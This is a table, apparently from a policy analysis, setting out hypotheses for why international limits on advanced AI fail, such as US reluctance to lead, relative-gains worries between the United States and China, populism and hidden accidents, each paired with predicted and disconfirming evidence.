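| Unwilling leading power | No binding limits on advanced AI while the United States refuses to lead | Binding limits that the United States joins without leading, or continued failure after it seriously offers to lead |
| Relative gains | The United States and China agree only on measures that leave the gap between them unchanged | The United States accepts a limit that lets China catch up, or China accepts one that keeps it behind |
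| Nationalist populism | Trump makes deals with Xi but gives no international body authority over American AI | His administration accepts international inspectors, or a later non-populist president refuses them too |
| Blaming foreigners | After a serious accident, the accused government denies responsibility and shares less information | It keeps helping investigators even while foreign leaders attack it |
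| Weak institutions | Governments hide serious accidents because no international rule makes them report | They report promptly without such a rule, or hide accidents after accepting one |
| Shortage at home | Governments share safety research but keep scarce defensive AI for themselves in an emergency | A government shares scarce defensive AI while its own hospitals are under attack |
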